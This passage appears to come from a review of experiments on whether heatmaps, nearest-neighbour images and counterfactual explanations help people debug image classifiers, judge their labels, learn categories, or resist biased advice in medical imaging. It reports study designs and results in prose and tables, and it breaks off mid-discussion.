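In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to judge whether an animal classifier was ready to be sold. They recruited the participants through a university mailing list, and more than 80% had some experience with machine learning. Participants acted as quality testers for a company that sells such classifiers. They saw photographs of dogs with the classifier's labels and heatmaps, rated its readiness from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and gave a reason.

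One classifier was sound. The others had these planted bugs:

- random values in place of the network's trained last layer
- training on randomly assigned labels
- test photographs of breeds that the network had never been trained on
- training photographs in which every breed had its own background, such as a canyon for beagles and a highway for pugs

Participants rejected the classifiers with the first three bugs mainly because the labels were wrong, and seldom gave the heatmaps as their reason. This was sensible, but it means the heatmaps contributed little. Adebayo and colleagues point out that people may rely less on labels in tasks where, unlike in naming familiar dog breeds, they cannot judge whether the labels are correct.

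The background bug is the real test of the maps, because the test photographs had the same backgrounds and the labels would have given little warning. The average ratings depended on the attribution method:

| | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound classifier | 3.88 | 3.77 | 2.81 |
| Classifier that relied on backgrounds | 2.35 | 1.98 | 3.05 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that participants failed to identify defective classifiers from heatmaps, which seems too harsh for two of the three methods. With Gradient (which Colin and colleagues call Saliency) and SmoothGrad, ratings fell by more than 1.5 points, and most participants said the map did not highlight what they had expected. But with Integrated Gradients, the flawed classifier did slightly better than the sound one. There was again no group without maps, and some participants may have become suspicious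 just from seeing that the pugs were standing on highways.

A second study added the missing control group. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. They told one randomly chosen group that the dog classifiers might rely on spurious cues and did not tell the other. Participants again rated the classifiers from 1 to 5, using the labels alone or the labels with one of three explanations: SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, or the training images that had most influenced the output. These are the median ratings:

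| What participants saw | Not told: sound / flawed | Told: sound / flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 4 / 4 | 3 / 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 / 3 | 4 / 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 / 3 | 3 / 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 / 3 | 3 / 3 |

People who saw only labels were willing to recommend the flawed classifier. Among participants who did not know about spurious cues, heatmaps lowered the median rating from 4 to 3, a statistically significant change. But 3 is the middle of the scale, so the heatmaps made people hesitate but not reject the classifier. Warning participants about spurious cues did not help those with heatmaps. Their median stayed at 3, and the difference from the labels-only group was no longer significant.

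Only people who had both the warning and TCAV scores rejected the flawed classifier, with a median of 2. A likely reason is that TCAV scores each concept separately, so a person who suspects a particular concept can look up its score. This works only if someone thought to include that concept.

### A heatmap that contains the answer

When heatmaps fail to help, either the map lacks the necessary information or people cannot use it. Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) distinguished these causes in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* by testing an "oracle" map, an artificial heatmap designed to give away the correct answer, alongside SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM maps.

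In the first task, participants chose between two networks meant to detect buses and trains. The flawed one had been trained on images of cars, vans and trucks labelled as buses and trains, so it had learned to detect cars instead. Participants studied 32 example images with both networks' outputs and confidence scores. They then answered 12 questions about which network was more likely to be right on a new image, and three about which to deploy. In the second task, a form of counterfactual simulation, they predicted whether the correctly trained network would change its output if a large block of the image were blurred.

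In the first task, when a network predicted a bus or train, the oracle highlighted a vehicle, or a rectangular area if the image had none. Otherwise, it highlighted some other object. If the two networks agreed, the more confident one got the brighter highlight, so the difference between the maps always indicated the right choice. In the second task, a highlighted vehicle meant that blurring could change the output, and a random scatter meant that it would not.

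Im and colleagues recruited 43 people with machine-learning experience, excluded one, and divided the rest among seven conditions. Some saw heatmaps only with the examples, and others also saw them with the test images.

| Explanation | Choosing the better network | Predicting the effect of blur |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 56.9% |
| SmoothGrad, examples only | 80.0% | 65.3% |
| Grad-CAM, examples only | 68.6% | 63.1% |
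| Oracle, examples only | 72.2% | 54.2% |
| SmoothGrad, examples and test | 48.9% | 63.3% |
| Grad-CAM, examples and test | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| Oracle, examples and test | 75.6% | 68.1% |

None of the differences from the no-explanation baseline was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Each condition had only five to seven people, so this is weak evidence that the explanations had no effect. The margins of error were about ten percentage points either way, and the study could easily have missed a useful gain. The difference closest to significance was a 19-point drop when people saw SmoothGrad maps with the test images.

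No real attribution method could put more information into the map for the first task than the oracle did. People who had the answer on the screen still got about a quarter of the questions wrong, so a more faithful method would not by itself solve that problem. However, participants had to work out the oracle's rules for themselves, and their interpretations varied widely. One participant thought that a network was detecting "long horizontal smears". They would probably have scored much higher after a minute's instruction, so the experiment is better evidence about untrained readers than about a fixed limit on what people can get from a heatmap.

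Im and colleagues also asked participants to describe the networks. Only the oracle maps in the first task made the descriptions more accurate, although Im and colleagues report this benefit for explanations in general. In that task, 42% of people with oracle maps mentioned that a network mistook cars for buses or trains, compared with 17% of those without explanations and 13% of those with real heatmaps. In the blurring task, people did better without explanations. The main pattern was that blurring did not change an output of "no bus or train", and 83% of people without explanations described it, compared with 33% of those with oracle maps and 13% of those with real ones. Im and colleagues suggest that people who had a map for every image read the maps one at a time and overlooked simple patterns across images.

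### How developers search

Professional developers have more time and can choose which images to inspect. Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022), in *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, first interviewed 18 practitioners about how they look for flaws. Many began with a single photograph, formed a hypothesis about what the classifier was using, and checked it on other photographs. Some wanted statistics to speed this up, such as how often the classifier relied on a cactus when it predicted a certain woodpecker.

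The team then built a tool with such features and watched 18 practitioners use it for an hour each. The tool combined SmoothGrad maps with written summaries of the classifier's features, a table of which species it confused, and a search function. The practitioners had to decide whether a classifier for ten bird species was ready for use. Some of the flaws planted in the classifier caused visible errors. For example, every training photograph of a gila woodpecker contained a cactus, but not every test photograph did. Other flaws led to correct labels for bad reasons, such as recognising hooded mergansers by the water around them.

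On average, participants found 3.5 flaws and a suitable remedy for each, and some experienced ones found seven. Several beginners found one or none because they did not know where to start. Some people took the explanations as confirmation of what they already believed and identified the wrong flaw. Participants did not think to look for flaws behind correct labels until the researchers prompted them. No group worked without explanations, so it is unknown how much the heatmaps helped. The table of species that the classifier confused may have led people to many of the visible errors.

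The same blind spot appears in the daily work of the five professionals whom Sun, Gao and colleagues (2023) interviewed for *Designing a Direct Feedback Loop between Humans and Convolutional Neural Networks*. All five used heatmaps for good reasons. One used them to compare networks, because they helped explain why one network suited a task better than another. When a map looked unreasonable, another went back to the training data to look for a gap.

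The developers had too many heatmaps to search. One, who worked on a detector for fake receipts, wanted to see the map for every image but usually had time to check only some of the images in a category with errors. Another, whose classifier had more than 4,000 classes, could examine only a few major ones. A third said that judging a network by its heatmaps was often "cherry picking", since nobody could tell whether a few strange maps were a pattern or noise.

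None of them could be sure that the images they picked covered every flaw. Finding the cactus doesn't tell a developer about the water, and a developer could easily fix the first flaw and stop there. Developers who mostly inspect errors are especially likely to miss a spurious cue that still gives correct labels. They may discover that kind of flaw only after release, when the cue and the class no longer appear together.

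Sun and colleagues tried to reduce the searching with a tool called DeepFuse. It runs an object detector on the images and lists the kinds of object in the highlighted regions, the most frequent first. A developer of a gender classifier can see at once that the heatmaps often highlight neckties or bicycles. Twelve engineers used DeepFuse to revise such a classifier, and each produced a more accurate one than an existing state-of-the-art technique did. But the tool also let them redraw the highlighted regions and retrain the network, so the result does not show that they found more flaws.

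### Confirming a suspicion and finding a surprise

A heatmap can highlight only what is in the image. In the 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues, one network had learned to classify any hand X-ray that carried a certain hospital tag as "pre-puberty". The team tested how strongly a network relied on such a cue by adding it to images that the network had put in other classes. They counted the network as flawed if more than 85% of those images switched to the cue's class, and as sound if fewer than 10% did.

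They then compared the flawed network's heatmaps with an ideal map that marked only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical and two unrelated images score close to 0. On X-rays with the tag, four attribution methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81. Someone who suspects the tag can therefore choose tagged X-rays and see the heatmaps highlight it, but anyone else has to come across a tagged X-ray by chance. If one X-ray in a hundred has the tag, a person who looks at heatmaps for 50 random X-rays has a 40% chance of seeing at least one with the tag.

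A cue without clear edges is harder to find in any case. When the spurious cue was a blurred background, scores were about 0.2 or lower, even though the image contained the blur.

*Explainer Divergence Scores* (2022) is more hopeful about unknown cues. It proposes a computed score for how well an explanation method separates flawed networks from sound ones when the cue is unknown, and concludes that some methods may be effective. The figures from Adebayo and colleagues are compatible with this conclusion. On X-rays without the tag, the flawed and sound networks' maps were only weakly similar for three of the four methods, so there was a difference to detect. But a developer normally has one network and no sound copy to compare it with, and may not recognise its maps as odd.

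A heatmap can seem to confirm a suspicion that is wrong. On tagged X-rays, the sound network's heatmaps scored between 0.46 and 0.61 against the ideal map of the tag, although this network did not rely on the tag. Such false alarms might also explain why workers in the caption experiment overrated the captions. A better test, which doesn't require a heatmap, is to add or remove the suspected cue and see whether the label changes. Adebayo and colleagues did this to verify their flawed networks, and Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues did it when they removed the captions.

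Heatmaps would therefore be most valuable for suggesting a cue that nobody had thought of. The LIME study is the best evidence here that they can do this, since 13 more students named the snow after seeing explanations, without being told what to look for. But the students had only ten photographs to examine, two of which contained revealing errors, and the cue was obvious. The practitioners in Balayn and colleagues' study also found unsuspected cues when errors led them to the right images, but they did not think to look when there were no errors.

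## Do heatmaps or example images help ordinary people classify better?

Most people who use a classifier want to know what is in the photograph rather than find the classifier's flaws. An explanation is useful to them if it helps them accept the classifier's right answers and reject its wrong ones.

### Good maps, bad maps and trust

In the age-guessing trial by Chu and colleagues, seeing the network's prediction made people more accurate, but adding a heatmap, good or bad, made no significant further difference. A bad heatmap could have been a useful warning, since a viewer who sees that it highlights the wall behind the person should rely less on the prediction.

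Chu and colleagues also measured trust, as the distance in years between a participant's guess and the network's prediction. All the predictions came from the same good network, so only the maps differed. People who saw genuine maps made guesses 0.4 years closer to the prediction than people who saw the prediction alone. People who saw random maps, or maps from the network trained on a spurious cue, made guesses 0.5 years further from the prediction than that same group. These differences go in the expected direction but are not statistically significant. The margins of error reach a year or more, so a modest effect on trust remains possible.

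Participants were tolerant of bad maps. When asked afterwards how understandable and reasonable the explanations were, they rated the genuine maps 5.4 out of 7 on average and the random ones 4.7. One person noticed that the AI had done "a poor job" of recognising the face but went along with it because the ages sounded mostly correct.

The heatmaps also did not protect people from bad predictions. When the network was far off and people's own guesses were good, seeing the prediction increased their error by about 1.1 years, with or without a genuine heatmap.

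Two simple changes to the display did as well as the real heatmap, with an average error of 8.0 years in all three groups. One introduced the network as a fallible teammate called Pat, with a picture of a robot, and the other showed the prediction as a range of ages. Heatmaps may add little for faces because people already look at wrinkles and eyes when they judge someone's age.

### Accepting or rejecting a label

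Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, tested heatmaps on ImageNet, the dataset for which researchers designed most attribution methods. About half of their 320 lay participants judged ImageNet photographs of all kinds, and the rest judged photographs from Stanford Dogs, a subset of ImageNet with 120 breeds.

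For each photograph, participants saw the label and confidence score from a standard network, ResNet-34, and answered yes or no when asked if the label was right. They first saw a short definition of the class and three training images from it, so they did not need prior knowledge of classes such as lorikeets. Each person answered 30 questions that counted. Ten more with obvious answers were mixed in to identify people who were not paying attention.

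One group in each half had only the label and the confidence score. The others also had one of these explanations:

- a Grad-CAM heatmap
- a heatmap from extremal perturbation, a method that searches for the small share of pixels that keeps the class's score as high as possible
- a map of the most conspicuous object, from a separate network that had no access to the classifier
- the three nearest neighbours of the photograph among the training images of the predicted class

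The object map is a placebo, and a strong one, because it looks like a sensible heatmap.

Each half of the study used 150 photographs that the classifier had labelled correctly, 150 that it had got wrong, and 150 adversarial images. An adversarial image is a photograph with tiny, deliberate changes to its pixels that make a classifier mislabel it but that people hardly notice. Two-thirds of the labels were therefore wrong. These are the average scores per person over all the images:

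| What people saw with the label | ImageNet | Stanford Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence score only | 72.44% | 61.71% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.58% | 60.56% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.85% | 56.67% |
| Object map (placebo) | 72.06% | 61.67% |
| Three nearest neighbours | 76.08% | 57.20% |

On ImageNet, the heatmaps made almost no difference, and the two genuine kinds were not significantly better than the placebo. People shown nearest neighbours did best, significantly better than those shown Grad-CAM or the object map. On dogs, people shown neighbours or extremal perturbation did significantly worse than those shown only the confidence score. Every group did worse on dogs than someone who rejected every label, which would have been right about 67% of the time.

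Few users will ever meet such a hostile set of images. To estimate performance in normal use, Nguyen and colleagues left out the adversarial images and sorted the others into six groups, according to whether the label was right and how confident the classifier was. They measured people's accuracy in each group and weighted it by how common such images are in the full collection:

estimated accuracy = Σ (group's share of the collection × people's accuracy in that group)

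The baseline for this second measure replaces the person with a simple rule, which accepts the classifier's label if the confidence is at least 55% (50% for dogs) and rejects it otherwise. This rule correctly accepts or rejects the label for 80.79% of ImageNet photographs and 81.14% of dog photographs.

On ImageNet, people who saw only the confidence score reached 84.79%, which beat the rule without any explanation. People who also saw Grad-CAM, the best of the heatmaps, reached 88.77%, and nearest neighbours helped about as much. This is a better result for heatmaps than the per-person table suggests. However, people who saw the object map, which contains no information about the classifier, also beat the rule by about six points or more, so perhaps half of Grad-CAM's four-point gain over the confidence score did not depend on such information.

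On dog images, people shown the confidence score alone or any of the heatmaps did worse than the rule. People shown nearest neighbours scored 82.88%, slightly better than the rule and the highest of any group, although nearest neighbours were among the worst explanations for dogs in the per-person table.

The two results fit together because neighbours made people more willing to accept labels. On natural dog photographs, people with neighbours accepted 73% of the labels, compared with 67% for people with only the confidence score. With the six groups of images weighted equally, neighbours raised accuracy on right labels from 75% to 80% but lowered it on wrong ones from 42% to 33%, so people became worse at telling the two apart. But a classifier in normal use is usually right, so accepting more of its labels raises overall accuracy. By these figures, neighbours improve overall accuracy when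 fewer than about a third of the labels are wrong.

On ImageNet, people judged both right and wrong labels more accurately when they saw neighbour images. When the classifier calls a bee-eater a lorikeet, for example, the three neighbours are lorikeets with a blue and orange pattern that the bird in the photograph lacks. A heatmap highlights the bird whether the label is right or wrong. How well a heatmap located the object had almost no relation to whether people judged the label correctly. But when the classifier mislabels a dog, the neighbours come from a breed so similar to the real one that a layperson takes them as confirming the label.

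Nguyen and colleagues repeated the ImageNet test with 11 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in machine learning. The six who saw nearest neighbours averaged 76.67%, and the five who saw Grad-CAM averaged 68.00%. With groups this small, the difference could be due to chance, and no experts worked with the confidence score alone. The result does not suggest that technical training is enough to make heatmaps helpful.

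### Matching patches and rival species

Three photographs of a similar bird do not show a layperson which details to compare. *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen, 2022) introduces two classifiers intended to solve this by comparing details. Each finds the 50 training images most similar to the photograph being classified. It then divides that photograph into a grid of 49 patches, looks for matching patches in each of the 50 images, and reranks the images by their five best matches. The most common class among the top 20 becomes the label.

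The explanation shows up to five of these training images, with boxes that link the five pairs of matching patches the classifier compared. In the 2021 study, by contrast, the classifier did not use the neighbours to make its decision.

About 60 people tested each type of explanation on each of two image datasets, ImageNet and a set covering 200 bird species. Half the labels were correct, so guessing would score 50%.

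| Explanation | ImageNet | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary network) | 81.56% | 65.50% |
| Nearest neighbours | 75.76% | 64.75% |
| Matched patches, first classifier | 78.87% | 67.64% |
| The same, with the boxes hidden | 77.72% | 64.12% |
| Matched patches, second classifier | 77.23% | 69.72% |
| The same, with the boxes hidden | 77.56% | 65.72% |

On birds, the boxes raised accuracy by about four points, a significant gain over both the hidden-box versions and the ordinary network without explanations. On ImageNet, the boxes made no significant difference, and the people who did best had no explanation. This seems to contradict the 2021 study, in which neighbours helped on ImageNet, but everyone in that study judged the outputs of one network. Here each classifier's users judged different photographs and different errors, so the ordinary network's errors may have been easier to spot.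 The comparisons with the boxes hidden avoid this problem, so the gain on birds is the most reliable result in the table.

Most of that gain came from rejecting wrong labels. People using the second patch-matching classifier rejected 53% of the wrong bird labels, compared with 41% for people given no explanation and 33% for those shown plain nearest neighbours. The patch-matching group also rejected correct labels slightly more often.

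A birdwatcher would probably be no better off with a patch-matching classifier than with the ordinary network, which is somewhat more accurate. Nguyen and colleagues estimated the accuracy of having the classifier decide the cases it is confident about and people decide the rest. On birds, the second patch-matching classifier and its users together reached 86.25%, while the ordinary network reached 87.38% by itself.

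The boxes still compare the photograph only with images of the predicted species. In *PCNN*, Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023) instead showed users one nearest neighbour from each of the classifier's five most probable species. If the classifier predicts "Caspian tern", the user also sees an elegant tern and other similar birds, and may notice that one of them matches the photograph better.

In a test with 60 lay people, 33 saw five images of the predicted species and 27 saw the five rivals. Each person judged 30 labels, again with about half of them wrong. The group that saw the rivals was more accurate overall (64.58% versus 54.55%). They rejected more of the wrong labels (49% versus 22%) but accepted fewer of the right ones (80% versus 91%).

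The improvement depends on the test's artificially high share of errors. The classifier is right on 88.59% of the bird photographs, so 1,000 ordinary photographs would contain about 114 errors. If people behaved as they did in the test, seeing rival species would help them catch 31 more of these errors but also lead them to reject about 99 more correct labels. Their accuracy would fall from about 83% to 76%, whereas accepting every label would give about 89%. Showing rival species still makes sense when missing an error is much worse than taking a second look. The test had no group without explanations, and the examples of the predicted species may have been a weak baseline, because plain neighbours had made people overly trusting in the 2022 study.

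The same idea worked more reliably for a machine. Nguyen and colleagues trained a second network to compare a photograph with its nearest neighbour from each of the ten species the classifier rated most probable, then used the second network's scores to re-rank those species. This raised the accuracy of their best bird classifier from 85.83% to 88.59%.

Another possibility is that people need to experiment with a classifier before they can judge it. Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues (2024, *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look does not always...*) built an interactive version of one of the patch-matching classifiers. Users could choose which patches of a bird photograph it compared, for instance by adding the beak to the body, and see whether the label changed.

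Eighteen people with machine-learning expertise made 1,400 decisions about whether the original label was right. They were right 73.57% of the time with the interactive version and 72.68% with the fixed explanation, a difference that was not significant. They caught about 60% of the wrong labels either way.

What users learned from their experiments depended on whether the classifier changed its label. When it changed a wrong label to the correct one, users rejected the original label 65% of the time. When it repeated the wrong label, they rejected it only 53% of the time, probably because they took the repetition as confirmation. Changes also misled some users when the original label was right. Their accuracy on those labels was 75% when the label changed, compared with 91% when it stayed the same. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that bird photographs left users little to correct, since the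 birds are mostly large and central and the classifier already focused on the right area. Cluttered scenes might give users more to correct.

### Learning to classify without the classifier

Heatmaps have helped people classify images most clearly in studies that used them as teaching material. Participants studied labelled images with the important regions highlighted, then classified new images with no label, confidence score or map.

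Mac Aodha, Su and colleagues (2018), in *Teaching Categories to Human Learners with Visual Explanations*, taught Mechanical Turk workers to classify butterflies (five species), retinal scans (healthy eyes and two disorders) and handwritten Chinese characters (three characters). Workers guessed the class of each of 20 teaching images. After each guess they saw the correct answer, and some also saw a heatmap that flashed on and off over the image. The heatmaps came from class activation mapping, a method closely related to Grad-CAM, and always explained the correct class. Workers then classified 20 test images without feedback.

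Some groups saw randomly chosen teaching images. For others, an algorithm chose images to suit a simple model of a learner, who holds one idea of the rule at a time and tends to drop it when an image contradicts it. The older algorithm, STRICT, looks for images that eliminate wrong ideas quickly. The new one, EXPLAIN, also prefers typical images and maps that are easy to read. It measures the difficulty of a map by its entropy:

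difficulty = −(1/J) · Σⱼ e(j) · log e(j)

Here e(j) is the brightness of pixel j, from 0 to 1, and J is the number of pixels. The difficulty is zero if every pixel is either fully highlighted or not at all, and it rises when many pixels are only partly highlighted.

| Teaching method | Butterflies | Retinal scans | Chinese characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random images, no maps | 65.20% | 51.05% | 47.05% |
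| Random images with maps | 67.31% | 62.58% | 58.90% |
| Images chosen by STRICT, no maps | 65.00% | 64.63% | 51.91% |
| Images chosen by EXPLAIN, with maps | 68.33% | 72.38% | 46.35% |

The first two rows isolate the effect of the heatmaps. On retinal scans and characters, the heatmaps raised test scores by more than 11 points. With about 40 people in each group, the two-point gain on butterflies could be due to chance. The last row combines the effects of the heatmaps and the choice of images, so the 72.38% for retinal scans can't be attributed to the heatmaps alone.

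Learners taught with EXPLAIN did no better on the Chinese characters than those who saw random images without maps. The fourth image in the lesson was an atypical example of one character. Most learners misread it, and they later did badly on that character in the test. The choice of images was probably at fault, since maps with random images had worked well. Mac Aodha and colleagues then had people judge which characters looked alike, rated the clarity of the maps by hand, and had the algorithm choose the images again. Scores rose to 65.44%.

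Grad-CAM maps for two similar species tend to highlight the same regions, as they did for the foxes. Counterfactual explanations instead mark the regions that would have to change for the classifier to choose the other class. According to *SCOUT* (2020), these explanations suit teaching because they show learners why their answer was wrong.

The first evidence that explanations help people classify better was weak. In *Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (2019), Goyal, Wu and colleagues taught people to distinguish bird species and then tested them. Learners who saw counterfactual explanations scored 78.77%, compared with 74.29% for those who saw Grad-CAM maps and 71.09% for those who saw neither. The counterfactual group's lead reached a confidence level of only 87% over the group that saw neither and 51% over the Grad-CAM group, both below the usual 95%.

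*A Generalized Explanation Framework for Visualization of Deep Learning Model Predictions* (Wang and Vasconcelos, 2023) found a much larger effect. Its method combines a map for the correct species, a map for the alternative, and the classifier's confidence to keep only the regions typical of one species but not the other. The learner sees a photograph of each species with these regions lit up and the rest darkened.

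The lesson was about two warblers that people cannot tell apart by colour alone. Before it, every learner chose "don't know" on all 20 test questions. After studying ten pairs of photographs with counterfactual highlights, learners classified 95% of new photographs correctly, compared with 77% for those who studied the same kind of pairs without highlights, 60% for those who saw randomly chosen regions highlighted, and 50% by chance. People therefore learned more with the highlights than from the photographs alone, and the low score with random regions makes it unlikely that highlighting helped merely by holding their attention. The size of the effect is uncertain because the account of the experiment omits the number of participants.

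There is good reason to expect heatmaps to work better in lessons than as advice. When a classifier gives advice, its heatmap explains the label even when the label is wrong, and can make the error look plausible. In a lesson, someone already knows the correct label, so the heatmap only has to show learners where to look, even if the network relied on something else. White spots on a butterfly's wing, for example, are worth pointing out if they distinguish the species.

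Lessons also give people time to find a pattern, as the wolf experiment did, while an adviser's heatmap has to be useful by itself. The heatmap also has to improve on a label and a confidence score that already supply most of the answer. Learners take the final test without either, so even a little new knowledge can raise their score.

These studies tested people straight after short lessons on two to five classes. They did not measure how much learners would remember a month later, or test whether the method would work for all 200 bird species.

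Chu and colleagues compared two uses of heatmaps among participants who guessed ages from photographs without seeing the network's predictions. One group saw a genuine heatmap for each face, which reduced their average error by 0.5 years, not a significant change. Another group had a short lesson before they began, in which they saw a collection of heatmaps and learned that the areas around the eyes and the lines on the face mattered most, followed by the mouth and nose. They also saw a reminder with every photograph. Their error fell by 1.2 years, which is significant, although the margins of error for the two groups overlap. Participants who saw only the network's prediction improved by 1.8 years.

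## Do heatmaps help doctors and other specialists?

A specialist can compare a heatmap with what they know about the disease or the defect. A radiologist knows that pneumonia affects the lungs, so a map that highlights the collarbone should look suspicious. But specialists also have less to gain from heatmaps, because they can often judge the image by themselves, and the classifier's prediction alone may correct much of what they miss.

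As in the age-guessing trial, separating these effects requires testing specialists alone, with the model's prediction, and with both the prediction and the heatmap. Many studies lack at least one of these three conditions.

### Grading diabetic eye disease

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the small blood vessels of the retina caused by diabetes. Doctors grade it from photographs of the back of the eye on a five-step scale, from no disease to the proliferative form, which threatens sight. In *Using a Deep Learning Algorithm and Integrated Gradients Explanation to Assist Grading*, Sayres, Taly and colleagues (2019) tested all three conditions with ten ophthalmologists and 1,796 photographs. The ophthalmologists saw the prediction as a bar chart of the classifier's scores for the five grades, and the heatmaps came from Integrated Gradients.

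| | Moderate or worse disease detected | Other eyes correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor alone | 79.4% | 96.6% |
| With predicted grades | 87.5% | 96.1% |
| With predicted grades and heatmap | 88.7% | 95.5% |

Nearly all the improvement came from the predicted grades. If 100 of every 1,000 photographs showed moderate or worse disease, doctors who saw the grades would find about eight more of these cases and raise four or five more false alarms. If they also saw the heatmap, they would find another one case and raise about five more false alarms. The heatmap's small extra effect could be chance, since the margins of error overlap.

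Sayres and colleagues found that assistance with heatmaps made doctors more likely to choose the exact grade for patients with the disease and less likely to do so for patients without it. Both effects were statistically significant. A heatmap gives the doctor places to inspect, and in a healthy eye a highlighted speck may start to look like a lesion.

*Using a deep learning algorithm and integrated gradient explanation to assist grading* (Taly, Joseph and colleagues, 2019), an earlier summary of the project, is more favourable to the heatmaps. It covers nine doctors and 1,804 photographs. On diseased eyes, doctors chose the exact grade 47.5% of the time alone, 56.9% with the predicted grades, and 61.5% with both the grades and heatmaps. The classifier alone scored 57.5%, about the same as doctors with the grades and somewhat below doctors who also had heatmaps. For most photographs, the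 heatmaps gave no benefit beyond the grades. They helped most when the classifier was unsure, when the photograph was poor, and when the eye had signs that doctors often missed, such as scars from laser treatment.

One reason may be that doctors already learn a good deal from the bar chart. *Improving the Effectiveness of Diabetic Retinopathy Models* (Sayres and Krause, 2018) describes a photograph of an eye with moderate disease for which the classifier gave "no disease" the highest score. Two of the three doctors who graded the photograph without the classifier's help also saw no disease. But the chart also showed some score for moderate disease, and all three doctors who saw the chart, without a heatmap, gave the correct grade.

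*Improving diabetic retinopathy screening using artificial intelligence* describes a later screening system that shows heatmaps only when the classifier predicts disease. The designers cite the extra time doctors need to read the maps. The rule should also prevent some overdiagnosis, although doctors will still see a map for a healthy eye that the classifier wrongly flags.

Results from other specialties are similar. A 2026 review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with a model's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw a SmoothGrad map. The gain from adding the map was not statistically significant, and it could be due to practice, because the neurosurgeons went through the conditions in that order. The study was one of only eight, about one in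 six, that the review rated as having a low risk of bias.

*Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* tested whether heatmaps help people diagnose genetic conditions from photographs of faces. Participants first chose among five conditions and "unaffected" without help. They then saw the classifier's predictions and probabilities, and one group also saw heatmaps and a relevance score for each region of the face. Participants found the support useful, especially when it agreed with their own reasoning, but it had little effect on how well they diagnosed.

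### Advice from a biased classifier

Averages like these can hide what happens when the advice is wrong, which is when a heatmap would be most valuable. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the effect of wrong advice in a randomised trial, published in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2023. The 457 participants were physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients. Each read descriptions of nine patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For every patient, they judged whether each of three conditions was present: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

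The first two cases came without a classifier's advice, and participants got 73% of these judgements right. Six cases then came with predictions. According to PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024), three of the cases in each series were systematically biased. The team had randomly assigned 226 participants to see heatmaps with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone. The Hospitalist gives the change in accuracy from the baseline for each group, in percentage points:

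| | Prediction alone | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Sound classifier | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased classifier | −11.3 | −9.1 |

When the classifier was sound, adding a heatmap to its prediction increased the benefit by 1.5 points. When the classifier was biased, its predictions alone caused a loss of 11.3 points, and adding heatmaps recovered 2.2 of them, which was not a significant improvement. Clinicians did much worse with biased predictions than with no predictions, whether or not they saw heatmaps. Most of the loss without heatmaps came from diagnosing conditions that the patients did not have, and heatmaps did little to prevent these errors.

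One biased classifier gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* shows its heatmap for a patient without pneumonia. The map highlights the bones, where low density is a sign of age, and areas outside the lungs. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected participants to notice such maps and stop relying on the predictions.

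Jabbour thinks clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate. Someone who thinks the highlights show roughly where the disease is, rather than what the classifier used, may not be alarmed when they fall on the ribs. These participants were also not radiologists, and they had laboratory results and symptoms to consider. If those fitted pneumonia, an odd map of the X-ray may not have seemed important. They also saw only three biased cases, mixed with three sound ones, so they had little chance to recognise a pattern, unlike the people who saw one map after another highlighting the snow behind wolves.

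Specialists in reading images may do better. Filippo Pesapane and colleagues (2026), at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan, asked six breast radiologists to read 200 mammograms three times, at least a month apart: alone, with a classifier's recommendation, and with the recommendation and a Grad-CAM map. The team secretly changed 30% of the recommendations by one category on a scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks, so the false advice was plausible.

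AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that the maps halved the influence of this advice. When radiologists saw the false recommendation before making their own decision, they followed it in 36.1% of cases without a map and 17.8% with one. When they saw it after a correct first reading, they changed their minds in 33.9% of cases without a map and 17.2% with one. When the advice came first, the least experienced readers improved most, from 41.7% to 20.0%. Even the most experienced still made a biased decision in about one in six altered cases with the maps.

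This is the strongest evidence that heatmaps protect against wrong advice, but the study's design allows other explanations. The session with maps always came last, so the radiologists had already practised on the same mammograms and seen some false recommendations. Only six radiologists took part. The team also created the errors by altering the classifier's output. If the maps still came from the unaltered classifier, a radiologist could have noticed that a map did not fit the recommendation. Such a mismatch is less likely when a classifier makes its own mistake, because the map and the recommendation then come from the same faulty calculation.

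### Good explanations for bad advice

In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when both the advice and its explanation vary in quality. They recruited 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. For each X-ray, the classifier suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and participants rated it "not present", "maybe present" or "definitely present". The suggestion was right 70% of the time.

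Each participant judged 20 X-rays in each of four conditions: no explanation, a Grad-CAM map, a written explanation, or both. The written explanations came from a language model attached to the classifier and trained on real radiology reports to link findings to evidence as doctors do. Three experienced radiologists rated how much of each explanation was clinically correct, on a scale from 1 to 7, but did not rate how faithful it was to the classifier.

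Across all cases, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. With 1,700 judgements in each, the study would probably have detected a large average benefit. But the average combines opposite effects, which depended on whether the explanation and the advice were of the same quality.

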